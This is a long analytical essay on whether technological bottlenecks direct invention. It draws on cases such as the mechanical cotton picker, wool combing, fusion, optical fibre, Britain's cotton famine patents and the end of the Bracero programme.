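By 1850 machines could remove the seeds from cotton, spin it and weave it, but people still picked it by hand. Farm Collector reports that Samuel Rembert and Jedediah Prescott of Memphis received the first American patent for a cotton harvester that year. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts over 1,800 harvesting patents in the next hundred years, but reports that none succeeded until International Harvester built a working model in 1942.

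Cotton is difficult to pick by machine. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* explains that the bolls (tufts) ripen at different times, so a picker has to go over the same row repeatedly without harming the plants. It also has to avoid picking up leaves and stems, because this "trash" discolours the cotton and lowers its price.

Some inventors worked on the problem for much of their careers. Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first picker in 1889 and travelled south every year for 20 years to test improvements. International Harvester later bought the rights to his patents, and its chief engineer, Clarence Hagen, began his own work in 1922. One of Hagen's early machines sucked up cotton through four hoses, each held by a man. In a contest near Dallas in 1924, one experienced field hand picked faster than the machine, and his cotton was cleaner.

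Campbell had used spindles, rotating rods that wind the fibres around themselves and pull them off the plant. A comb then has to strip the cotton from the spindle. Cotton was hard to remove from barbed spindles, but smooth ones did not grip it. Hagen tried spindles of many lengths, widths and shapes without success. John Rust, who had picked cotton as a child in Texas, found the answer in 1927. He remembered that morning dew made the cotton stick to his fingers, and that his grandmother used to wet the spindle of her spinning wheel. He licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that it worked.

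Rust's idea needed no new science, so someone could have had it in 1870. If more inventors had worked on the problem, especially inventors who had picked cotton, one of them might well have found it sooner.

The wet spindle did not end the delay. By 1933 Rust's machine could pick 2,500 pounds of cotton in a day, more than a field hand might pick in two weeks. But its spindles clogged and bent, and in the early 1940s Rust decided to "put the whole business in the shed". He and his brother Mack had spent much of the 1930s moving from town to town in search of money. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the brothers eventually owned 47 patents.

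Hagen had also tried wet spindles and was starting to build 20 experimental machines when the stock market crashed in 1929. He shut the project down, and the company did little more until 1940. Hagen then had the tractor drive backwards along the rows, so that the spindles reached the plants before the tractor could knock any cotton off. In December 1942 the company's chairman announced that the picker was ready for production. Wartime restrictions on steel postponed large-scale manufacture, and the first factory built to make the picker opened in 1948. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) describes the production machines as having spindles that were both barbed and wet.

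This history gives some rare evidence on the speed claim, because the crash that reduced the research was unrelated to how difficult the research was. Hagen needed only about two years once work resumed, so steady funding might have produced a picker up to ten years earlier. But Rust kept working through the 1930s and still had no reliable machine, and Hagen might have met the same breakdowns.

Rust would also have had few customers. A field hand earned a dollar a day or less, and even a ten-year-old could pick 150 pounds in a day. At those rates, picking 2,500 pounds by hand cost about $17 in wages. That was the most his machine could save in a day, before the planter paid for the machine, a tractor, a driver and repairs, and accepted a lower price for dirtier cotton. Many people feared what the machine would do to millions of field hands during the Depression. A Mississippi newspaper called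 for it to be sunk in the river, and the political boss of Memphis wanted a law to keep it out of Tennessee.

How planters hired workers may have weakened the incentive further. *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South* (Whatley 1985) argues that annual labour contracts discouraged both invention and partial mechanization. *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (Whatley 1987) presents further evidence that such contracts held mechanization back. A planter who had to keep a family all year to get the weeding done would have saved little by using a machine at harvest. Effective herbicides did not arrive until the mid-1950s, so the lack of a mechanical weeder made a mechanical picker less valuable, and each lag helped to prolong the other.

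Heinicke and Grove doubt that southern institutions did much to slow the picker's spread after 1948, although they allow that institutions may have weakened the incentive to invent it. Nearly all of the delay came before there was a machine worth buying. Machines picked 10% of the American crop by 1951 and 90% about 16 years later, whereas the 265 technologies in a survey that Heinicke and Grove cite took an average of 41 years to go from 10% to 90%.

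The Second World War helped to end the bottleneck in cotton picking. Workers left for the army and for northern factories, and crops sometimes rotted in the fields. The historian Gavin Wright, whom Heinicke and Grove cite, sees the picker's emergence as a response to this scarcity. The dates fit his view only partly, since Rust's wet spindle and Hagen's new layout both came before the United States entered the war. The shortage seems to have created a market for a machine that engineers had nearly finished.

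Rising wages outside farming probably mattered more for adoption. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attribute 79% of the decline in hand picking to these higher wages. *Post–World War II Cotton Harvest Mechanization* concludes nearly the opposite, that falling demand for pickers, partly because of the machines, reduced their numbers more than falling supply did.

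### Wool combing

Making worsted, a smooth woollen yarn, requires combing the wool to separate the long fibres from the short ones. Edmund Cartwright began trying to mechanise combing soon after inventing his power loom. *The Industrial Revolution* credits him with perfecting a combing machine between 1790 and 1792, and repeats his estimate that three machines, an overlooker and ten children could comb 240 pounds of wool in twelve hours. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering's *The 19th Century* instead calls his attempts impractical, though useful for identifying the main problems.

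Later events fit the second judgment better. In *Letters on the Cloth Districts of Yorkshire, 1849-50*, the journalist Angus Reach reported that Bradford alone still had about 15,000 hand combers, who dragged wool through rows of heated spikes in rooms at nearly 85°F. A machine could do about ten times as much work as a man, but employers generally used machines only for the coarsest wool, and the combers were not very worried.

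In 1850 Samuel Lister of Bradford patented a combing machine suited to long wools, and in 1853 James Noble of Leicester devised one for short and intermediate wools. By 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Woollen and Worsted Manufactures* reported that machines were rapidly gaining ground, although hand combing was still common. Noble's design dominated the English system of wool processing until about the 1960s.

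Noble's machine had a large rotating ring of heated pins with two smaller rings inside it, almost touching its inner edge. Where each small ring came closest to the large one, a brush pressed the wool into the pins of both. As the rings turned and drew apart, each ring's pins combed the fibres that the other held. Rollers pulled away the long fibres and left the short ones among the pins.

Political opposition does not explain the 60-year delay. Parliament received more than forty petitions for a bill against Cartwright's machine but, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, rejected the bill. Cheap labour doesn't explain the timing either. When the good machines arrived, hand combers were the worst-paid workers in the worsted trade, so each machine saved less in wages than it would have if combers had been well paid. Reach mentions three recent strikes that had raised combers' pay by more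 than 3 shillings a week, which might have given employers a reason to mechanise of the kind Rosenberg described. But work on the machines was probably under way before those strikes. According to the University of Bradford's *Papers of Sir Isaac Holden and Family*, Holden had introduced mechanical combing at the worsted mill he managed until 1846, and he took out a joint patent with Lister in 1847.

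The most likely cause is that combing was mechanically difficult, particularly for finer and shorter wools. Better engineering and repeated trials eventually overcame the difficulty, and more mechanics could probably have run those trials sooner.

### Batteries for electric cars

Around 1900 electric cars competed seriously with petrol cars, but heavy lead-acid batteries limited their range. Thomas Edison spent most of a decade on a nickel-iron alternative. He began selling it in 1903 but withdrew it because cells leaked and lost capacity. He brought out a durable version in about 1909, when Henry Ford was already selling the Model T.

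A lead-acid battery still stores only about 35 watt-hours per kilogram. A 400-kilogram pack therefore holds about 14 kilowatt-hours, enough to take a car that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre roughly 70 kilometres. A lithium-ion pack of the same weight, at 160 watt-hours per kilogram, would take the car roughly 320 kilometres.

No amount of work on lead could have closed that gap. The energy a battery can store depends on the voltage of its chemical reaction and the weight of the materials that react, and lead is very heavy. Lithium is light and gives a high voltage, but it reacts violently with water, so a lithium battery needs a water-free liquid between its electrodes. A rechargeable one also needs electrodes that can absorb and release lithium many times without falling apart. Chemists in Edison's day knew of no suitable materials.

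Stanley Whittingham developed a rechargeable lithium battery in the 1970s at Exxon, an oil company that was looking for alternatives to oil. The battery's metallic lithium was a fire hazard. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better material for the positive electrode, and in 1985 Akira Yoshino in Japan replaced the metallic lithium with a carbon material. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for video cameras in 1991. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells of a type made for laptops.

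The direction claim therefore explains only part of this history. Interest in electric cars encouraged the early lithium work, but makers of portable electronics turned it into a product because their customers would pay far more than motorists for each unit of stored energy. Electric cars had also almost disappeared from the roads by the 1930s, and for several decades few people were trying to build a better battery for them.

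### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had research programmes by the early 1950s. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would have to achieve. In its usual modern form, his condition is that

n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

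where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is their temperature in energy units, and τ is the time the hot gas, or *plasma*, takes to lose its heat. It gives an independent measure of the lag.

By this measure, the best machines improved more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet that its lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity. But after more than 70 years of research, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

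Early fusion researchers underestimated how easily a plasma becomes unstable and leaks heat, and they could find out only by building machines. In the simplest picture, the time heat takes to escape grows with the square of the plasma's radius. Doubling the radius multiplies that time by four but the volume by eight, and the cost rises steeply. Each big step has therefore required a larger machine and a long wait. The governments behind ITER, the largest such machine, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected it to start about ten years later. The schedule announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

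More physicists could analyse results faster, but they still had to wait for each machine to be finished. More money might have helped by paying for several machines at once. Some help came from outside the field, as it did with batteries. Superconductors of a type discovered in 1986 can produce stronger magnetic fields, which hold a plasma better, and several companies now use them in smaller fusion machines.

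### Nuclear waste

When an interviewer asked Hughes in 1985 for a present-day reverse salient, he named the disposal of waste from nuclear power plants, according to American Heritage. The US National Academy of Sciences had already recommended burying such waste in deep salt formations in 1957, and a 1982 law required the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 1998.

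In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site for a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the plan for decades. The department spent billions of dollars on research and applied for a licence in 2008, but a new administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010. In 2026 the United States still has no permanent repository, and power companies keep most of the spent fuel at the plants in pools and in steel and concrete casks.

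Finland faced the same technical problem and got much further. Its law gave the local municipality a veto, Eurajoki agreed to accept a repository, and parliament approved the plan in 2001. The Finns have since dug the tunnels, and Sweden began building its own repository in 2025. Politics was not the only difficulty at Yucca Mountain, because scientists also argued about the rock, but Nevada's opposition would probably have continued however many more studies were done. London's electricity supply had met a similar obstacle.

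How much this lag holds nuclear power back is debatable. Casks are a tolerable substitute for a repository, and American reactors have kept running. But a 1976 California law bars new reactors until the federal government approves a means of disposal, so the lack of one prevents new construction there.

### Which delays more researchers could have shortened

| Lag | First serious attempt | Working solution | Main causes of delay |
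|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton picking | 1850 | 1942 | Mechanical difficulty, cheap labour, interrupted funding |
| Wool combing | about 1790 | 1850–53 | Mechanical difficulty |
| Electric-car batteries | about 1900 | 1991 (cells), 2008 (car) | Physical limit of lead, missing chemistry |
| Fusion power | early 1950s | none yet | Missing physics, slow and expensive experiments |
| Nuclear waste (US) | 1957 | none yet | Lack of political consent |

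More researchers would probably have helped most with the two mechanical problems, where progress came from trying many designs. Even there, the gain was limited because inventors could test a cotton picker only while the cotton was ripe. International Harvester lengthened its testing season by starting in southern Texas in late July and following the harvest north, but a team that found a fault in October still had to wait for the next crop. Ten teams could have tested ten designs in one autumn but could not have completed ten successive rounds of testing and redesign, and a machine with many faults needs several rounds. Fusion research has the same problem, but its rounds are years or decades apart instead of months.

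Whether more research would have helped is harder to judge when the cause was missing knowledge. More chemists would presumably have discovered the materials for lithium batteries sooner, but a car maker in 1910 could not have known which branch of chemistry to fund. Putting more researchers on the battery would have meant more work on lead batteries, which had too little room for improvement. When a physical limit causes the bottleneck, extra research helps mainly if it shows people sooner that they should try something else.

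Cheap labour and political consent are different, because they affect whether a solution is used as well as the search for one. Better engineering could have overcome low wages in the cotton fields, but only by making the mechanical picker very cheap. Research could do even less about Nevada's refusal.

These cases show that a lag can last for decades even when it attracts sustained effort. They cannot show how often this happens, because they were chosen for being slow to resolve, and most of Rosenberg's and Hughes's examples have the opposite bias. Adding more cases of either kind, such as the delay in fetching data from computer memory, would not solve this problem. To estimate how often lags persist, a researcher would have to start with a list of lags that engineers complained about at one date, say 1900, before anyone knew the outcomes, and trace what happened to each one.

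## Other explanations of the same case histories

Historians and sociologists have explained many inventions without treating bottlenecks as the main cause. Some argue that a bottleneck exists only for people who have a particular goal. Others point to inventions that did not respond to an existing failure, or say that the supply of knowledge determines which problems get solved. These arguments narrow the claim that bottlenecks direct invention but don't refute it. Hindsight is a more serious objection, because if a historian can find a bottleneck behind any solved problem, no evidence could count against the claim.

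### Whose goal makes it a lag?

A ballistic missile steers with gyroscopes, which track direction, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. Errors in either make the warhead miss. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers improved these instruments, first in a 1987 essay and then in his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He treated the gyroscope as a reverse salient, but how far it lagged depended on what the missile was for.

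Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If errors are equally likely in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance R of the target is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a missile's circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half its warheads land, is 2 kilometres. A warhead that has to land within 5 kilometres of a city centre has a 99% chance of doing so, but one that has to land within 400 metres of a buried missile silo has only a 3% chance. Reducing the CEP to 200 metres raises the silo figure to 94% and adds about one percentage point to the city figure. Better gyroscopes therefore greatly help a planner who wants to destroy silos but barely help one who threatens cities.

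In MacKenzie's account, the US Navy around 1960 wanted its Polaris missile mainly as a deterrent that could survive a surprise attack, while the Air Force put more weight on hitting military targets. Airlines navigated with similar instruments but accepted an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, so manufacturers worked on making the instruments cheaper and more reliable. This comparison supports a narrower version of the claim that bottlenecks direct invention, because engineers working on much the same component improved whichever quality their customers found lacking.

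In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued that something counts as a problem only when some social group has it. Their main example is the bicycle. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front hub, so one turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. This was only about 10 feet, so makers built front wheels up to 60 inches across, which gave nearly 16 (Scientific American, 1973). The high wheel corrected a lag for the athletic young men who rode it, but it was dangerous for women and older men, as Rosen recounts in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. A chain and sockets later gave the same distance per turn with a small wheel. The low gearing explains why makers wanted a change, but the low-wheeled bicycle's success can't be explained without the other riders' goals.

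The air tyre is a harder case for the direction claim. Its first promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, but according to UMSL, vibration did not concern sporting cyclists. They accepted the tyre as a way to go faster after riders using it began winning races. The wish for speed explains why racers adopted the tyre but not why anyone invented it. A defender of the claim can reply that vibration was also a lag, for other riders, and that the inventor started from that problem. The historian Nick Clayton has disputed Pinch and Bijker's version of the bicycle's history, so the details may be unreliable.

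Groups also differ in how much they can pay. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticize this approach for neglecting social structure, including such differences in power. A case from the historian David Noble, retold in the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), shows why these differences matter. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted its contractors to depend less on skilled machinists, who might strike, and it hired an MIT laboratory to develop machine tools that followed numerical instructions. Toolmakers were reluctant to invest because machinists could already do most jobs. The Air Force bought a hundred machines for contractors and made some contracts conditional on their use. Other customers did not adopt them widely until the mid-1970s, after Japanese firms had replaced the hardwired circuits with minicomputers.

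For the Air Force, the lag was in its control over production, and it had the money to direct research at that. People with different goals can also disagree about whether anything lags. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, cites Shannon Brown's finding that the hindrances to electrification in the US Army were administrative and reflected officers' reasonable preferences. Hughes allowed for social lags of this kind, but an officer content with the old equipment would not agree that anything was lagging. The direction claim therefore has to specify a goal and a group with the means to pursue it. Disagreement about goals can then help test the claim, because groups with different goals should direct their research differently.

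### Inventions that answered no present failure

The engineers Rosenberg described usually started from a problem they already had. The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the jet engine began instead with a predicted problem. Propellers worked well in the late 1920s, but aerodynamic theory implied that they would work badly at much higher speeds. Constant called this a *presumptive anomaly*, meaning that the existing technology has not failed, but science suggests that it will fail under future conditions or that a different technology would do much better.

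The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft at speed V while it goes round at speed U, so its total speed through the air is

√(V² + U²)

A propeller tip circling at 250 metres per second on an aircraft flying at 250 miles an hour (112 metres per second) has a total speed of 274 metres per second, or about 80% of the speed of sound near the ground. At 500 miles an hour, the tip's total speed is 335 metres per second, which is faster than sound in the cold air at 35,000 feet. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains that the compression of air has only minor effects on a wing's drag up to about 70% or 80% of the speed of sound. Beyond that, shock waves form and waste energy, and the same happens with propeller blades.

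A jet engine becomes more efficient as the aircraft flies faster. If the aircraft flies at speed V and the exhaust leaves the engine at speed J, the share of the engine's useful energy that pushes the aircraft forward is 2V/(V + J). With J at 600 metres per second, the share is 31% at 250 miles an hour and 54% at 500. In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, a report for the American government in the early 1920s, Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same work. He found that the jet's disadvantage shrank with speed, but he saw no prospect of aircraft flying fast enough for this to matter.

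In a 1928 thesis, Frank Whittle, a British air force cadet, discussed flying at 500 miles an hour at high altitude, when fighters in service flew at less than 200. He applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930. Hans von Ohain developed one independently in Germany, and it powered the first jet flight in 1939. During the Second World War, fast propeller-driven fighters began to suffer serious and sometimes fatal effects as they approached the speed of sound, so the theorists had been right about the limit.

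The direction claim could still hold if expected lags also attract effort. Edison may have foreseen the cost of copper, and Cartwright heard about a surplus of yarn that had not yet arrived. The Sidewinder missile had a similar origin. According to Invention & Technology, the American weapons designer William McLean became convinced that no aiming system would let an unguided rocket hit a target that could swerve. The Navy and Air Force had specified all-weather missiles, which required radar. McLean chose infrared detectors, which did not work through clouds but were the size of a dime and would fit in the nose of a small rocket.

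Including expected lags creates a problem, however, because only people who understand and believe the theory will notice a future limit, whereas an overworked cutting tool gives trouble every day. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg recounts that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged aircraft gas turbines impractical in 1940 because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one for piston engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Most aircraft engineers had spent the 1930s improving piston engines and propellers, and Rosenberg cites surveys in which about 80% of research and development spending went into existing products. A foreseen limit seems to have directed a few people towards something radical while the rest worked on present faults.

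The laser is a clearer exception, since it came from pure research rather than from a bottleneck in the telephone network, and was not an obvious substitute for anything. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent, because light waves had never mattered to telephone communications. By 1988 a transatlantic cable using lasers and optical fibre could carry 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. The laser shows that not all major inventions start from bottlenecks, but the claim that bottlenecks direct invention does not require that they all do.

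### Was the knowledge there?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr objects that invention varies over time while necessity stays more or less constant. People had wanted to fly for centuries before 1783, when Joseph de Montgolfier's hot-air balloon carried two men into the air, and they did not want it more that year. Earlier experimenters had imitated the flapping of birds. Mokyr calls the balloon a *macroinvention*, a radical idea without clear ancestors, as distinct from the *microinventions* that improve existing techniques. As the Boston Fed summarizes his argument, small improvements eventually run out, so progress would become very slow without radical ideas.

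This is a good objection to explanations that rely on permanent human needs, but it is less effective against Rosenberg, because imbalances often begin at an identifiable time. Lathes, for example, became too weak for their cutting tools only when high-speed steel arrived. Cotton picking fits Mokyr's argument better. Planters had much the same problem in 1850 as in 1940, so the problem alone cannot explain when a solution appeared.

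In 1979, David Mowery and Rosenberg himself made a related criticism of studies that had credited market demand with most successful innovations. Many of these studies used "demand" to mean almost any human need. Every successful product meets some need, so a sample of successes will always seem to support the theory. To show that demand caused an innovation, a researcher would have to show that demand rose first and that inventors were not simply responding to new technical possibilities. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that innovation requires both a market and the knowledge to serve it. A claim that a bottleneck caused an invention needs the same evidence about timing and technical possibilities.

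Measuring the contribution of knowledge has proved difficult. Pinch and Bijker describe two American attempts from the 1960s. Project Hindsight, which the Defense Department funded, traced most technological growth to engineering and to research with a practical mission. The National Science Foundation responded by funding Project TRACES, which traced most of it to basic science. Each finding suited its sponsor, but Hindsight also covered only about the previous 20 years and TRACES about 50, so basic research had much longer to prove useful in TRACES.

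In a 1976 article, which Shields discusses, Hughes examined the loss of power between the wires of transmission lines as companies raised the voltage. Engineers at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell worked on the loss independently and eventually eliminated it. Hughes argued that the needs of a growing system, rather than a new scientific discovery, had drawn them to the problem. Three people in different places chose the same problem at about the same time, which is reasonable evidence that the bottleneck directed their work, although all three could also have drawn on the same knowledge.

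A shortage of knowledge is a bigger problem for the claim that invention relieves bottlenecks than for the claim that bottlenecks direct invention. Sixteenth-century armourers, for example, put a great deal of effort into a problem they could not solve. But knowledge can also affect direction, because an inventor who learns of a new technique may look for a use for it. The rush of new spinning machines after Arkwright's patent of 1775 looks like an example.

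A researcher can separate the effect of a lag from that of knowledge if the lag changes while knowledge stays the same. Parliament's repeal of the Combination Acts in 1824 came close to this, because it made labour trouble more likely without adding to mechanical knowledge. The link between strikes and textile patents then grew stronger, so knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, at least for improvements to machines that engineers already partly understood.

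### How to rule out hindsight

Hughes's definition leaves room for circular reasoning. Shields derives four conditions for a reverse salient from Hughes's writings: it restricts an expanding system, people able to correct it have identified it or could do so, it blocks an important goal, and it is specific to that system. If a historian counts only the reverse salients that someone actually identified, nearly all of them will have attracted some attention. Shields also points out that Hughes, in a 1987 essay, blamed reverse salients for the stalling of nuclear power without specifying them. With a concept this loose, a historian can decide that the reverse salient was whatever problem inventors worked on, and that the problems they ignored were unimportant.

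Hindsight does not always distort the history, because engineers can often measure a problem before they know the solution. In the early 1930s, American aircraft designers wanted more speed, and the drag of fixed landing gear was one obstacle. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Going from 150 to 250 miles an hour therefore multiplies the landing gear's drag by about 2.8 and the power needed to overcome it by about 4.6. A designer could calculate this without knowing which remedy would succeed.

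In the engineer Walter Vincenti's account, the best way to reduce the drag of landing gear was far from obvious. John Northrop enclosed the wheels of his aircraft in streamlined "trousers" from 1931 to 1934, because wind-tunnel tests showed that these reduced drag almost as much as retracting the wheels, and retraction would have interrupted the structure of his wings. He gradually changed his mind as speeds rose. Retracting gear still leaked hydraulic fluid until 1940, when aircraft makers began to use a rubber O-ring that Niels Christensen had perfected while working on car brakes. Vincenti concluded that the designers had foreseen neither the progression nor the outcome. But both the trousers and the retracting gear were meant to reduce drag, so the claim that bottlenecks direct invention does not depend on which one succeeded.

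Optical fibre comes even closer to a proper test. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telecommunications laboratory, calculated that fibre would become useful for telephone lines if its losses fell to about 20 decibels per kilometre, which leaves 1% of the light after a kilometre. The glass then available lost about 1,000, leaving 1% after only 20 metres. Someone reading their paper that year could have predicted that researchers would turn to purer glass, and the prediction could have failed. In 1970 a team at the American company Corning made a fibre that met the target.

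Even this example is incomplete, because a historian can pick out a success like this afterwards. A full test would fix the goal, measure how far every important component fell short of it at a given date, and then count the research on each, including the components that nobody managed to improve. It would also allow for how easy each was to improve. Publishing a target can attract researchers by itself, so routine performance figures would be a better measure of the lag than an engineer's appeal for help. If research went no more often to the components furthest behind than to those that had kept pace and were as easy to improve, the claim that bottlenecks direct invention would be false for that technology.

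## Natural experiments in which an input became scarce

Tests that thorough are rare, but studies of sudden shortages come fairly close. When a war or a new law makes an input scarce, researchers can compare inventions that would ease the shortage with similar inventions that would not.

A case history cannot show what inventors would have done without the lag, but a sudden shortage lets economists estimate it. Suppose patents for a machine that eases the shortage rise from 10 a year to 36, while patents for similar machines that don't ease it rise from 10 to 12. General growth explains a factor of 1.2, so the remaining threefold increase is attributed to the shortage. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the shortage, which is easier to believe if they followed similar trends beforehand and if the shortage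 had nothing to do with the inventors.

### Britain's cotton famine

In 1860 the American South supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton. The Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British cotton production fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used this shock to test the theory of directed technical change.

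The mills turned to India, whose share of British cotton imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was harder to prepare for spinning. Its seeds were unusually small and clung to the plant. The churka, the hand-operated Indian machine for removing them, was slow and often ineffective, while the American saw gin cut up the fibres, which were already short. Exporters compressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, which made it hard to open out. The plants were leafy, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight.

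The bottleneck was therefore in three kinds of machinery: gins, which remove the seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the cotton; and the parts of carding machines that take out dirt. Hanlon counted British patents for these from 1855 to 1876 and compared them with patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning machinery.

Patents for the three kinds roughly tripled during the war relative to those for the other 19. Their share of the total rose from about 5% to more than 15% and was back to 6% by 1867. Hanlon checked whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation for all 1,540 possible groups of three among the 22 kinds of machine, and virtually none showed as large an increase. The increase is still statistically significant under a stricter test that allows for the small number of affected groups, but only just. Owners paid to renew fewer than one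 in five patents after three years. Renewed patents for the three kinds also more than tripled, although this increase is less certain under the stricter test.

Inventors responded fastest where they could modify an existing machine. Carding patents rose first, while gin patents did not peak until 1863–64. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. It had apparently never made gins before, and it went through four gin designs in four years.

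The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell at first, as one would expect when Indian cotton became relatively more plentiful. But from October 1862 it recovered, and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. In 1866 it was about as high as in 1858, when a rebellion in India had cut supplies, even though Britain imported five times as much Indian cotton in 1866. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American, but their suppliers were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

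Hanlon attributes the recovery to the new machines, which made Indian cotton more useful. The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because the price began to rise before gin patents peaked. Hanlon replies that many carding and opening patents already existed by then, and that merchants who expected better machines could store cotton for up to a year.

Inventors in this case worked on Indian cotton, which had become relatively abundant, rather than on ways to use less American cotton. Acemoglu's model predicts this when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, and it predicts that the relative price will return exactly to its old level when σ is 2. One earlier estimate of σ for Indian and American cotton was 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5, but they were imprecise and are hard to reconcile with the prices, because at σ = 5.5 the model implies that a tenfold rise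 in the relative supply of Indian cotton would eventually multiply its relative price by more than 3,000.

Rosenberg's theory explains the same facts without an estimate of σ. Once the mills switched to Indian cotton, their cleaning machinery lagged behind their spinning machinery, so inventors worked on the cleaning machinery. Hanlon considers a third possibility, that machine makers improved these machines simply because they were building more of them, but leaves it for future research. In that case, the patents would have resulted more from practice than from deliberate search.

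The new machines helped only a little relative to the size of the shortage. Hanlon estimates that mills at first lost 22% of Indian cotton's weight as waste, and 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–68. Each pound of cotton therefore yielded 5% to 8% more yarn. Waste is only one part of productivity, but even a much larger gain would not have replaced the missing cotton. Indian farmers and the end of the war did more to relieve the shortage.

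### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to December 1964, the bracero programme let Mexican workers into the United States for seasonal jobs, mostly on farms. The government ended it to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether inventors then shifted their work towards the crops that had lost the most labour.

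San compared 16 crops. Foreign workers had supplied 55% of seasonal labour in lettuce but only 2% in tobacco. A computer search assigned each of 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 to the first of the 16 crops named in its text. For each extra percentage point of foreign labour before 1965, a crop gained 3.3% more patents a year afterwards. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher than another's, a typical difference, therefore gained about 70% more patents. Weighting patents by later citations reduces the estimate for each percentage point from 3.3% to 2.3%.

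Patents for the more exposed crops had not been growing faster before 1965, so the end of the programme probably caused the difference. San also compared the effect across tasks. Harvesting took about half of the labour and showed the full effect. Cultivation took about a quarter and showed a much smaller effect, while work on the soil took even less and showed no clear effect. This is good evidence for the direction claim, because a general research boom, such as one in lettuce research, would have raised patents for every task.

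The response peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least 15. San takes its early start as a sign that some machines were nearly ready, and its persistence as a sign that the shortage also led to new ones. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers few crops and uses all foreign workers as a proxy for braceros, although about 95% of foreign farm workers at the time were Mexican.

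Farmers could also respond by adopting existing machines. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. Machines that roughly doubled the amount of tomatoes each worker could harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. California's growers adopted them rapidly once the programme ended, whereas Ohio's, who had employed hardly any braceros, did not. The loss of braceros also seems to have sped up the adoption of existing machines for cotton and sugar beet.

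Growers of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machines. In all five crops, production in the states that had lost the most workers fell relative to other states and stayed lower for years.

The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, yet farm wages there rose no faster than in states that had never had braceros. Clemens and colleagues calculate that wages would have risen by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing else. The self-acting mule also appeared without a rise in spinners' pay. In both cases, employers seem to have responded more to the risk of having no workers than to a higher wage.

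Invention did not make up for the farmers' loss. San found that farmland in the most exposed counties of the bracero states lost value relative to other farmland and had not recovered by 1982. The lower relative land values and smaller harvests show that inventors left much of the problem unsolved, even though they patented more in response to it.

### Energy prices after 1973

The oil crises of the 1970s were a less tidy experiment, because they affected the whole economy and lasted for years. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 technologies. Half of these technologies supplied energy, as solar power does, and half saved it, for example by reusing waste heat from factories.

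Popp had no comparison group of inventors unaffected by energy prices, so he measured each technology's patents as a share of all American patents. This removes changes that affected every field, such as a general decline in patenting. It doesn't remove other influences specific to energy research, although Popp allowed for government spending on it. The long-run elasticity in the published version, from 2002, is about 0.35, which means that a doubling of energy prices would eventually raise these technologies' share of patents by a little over a quarter.

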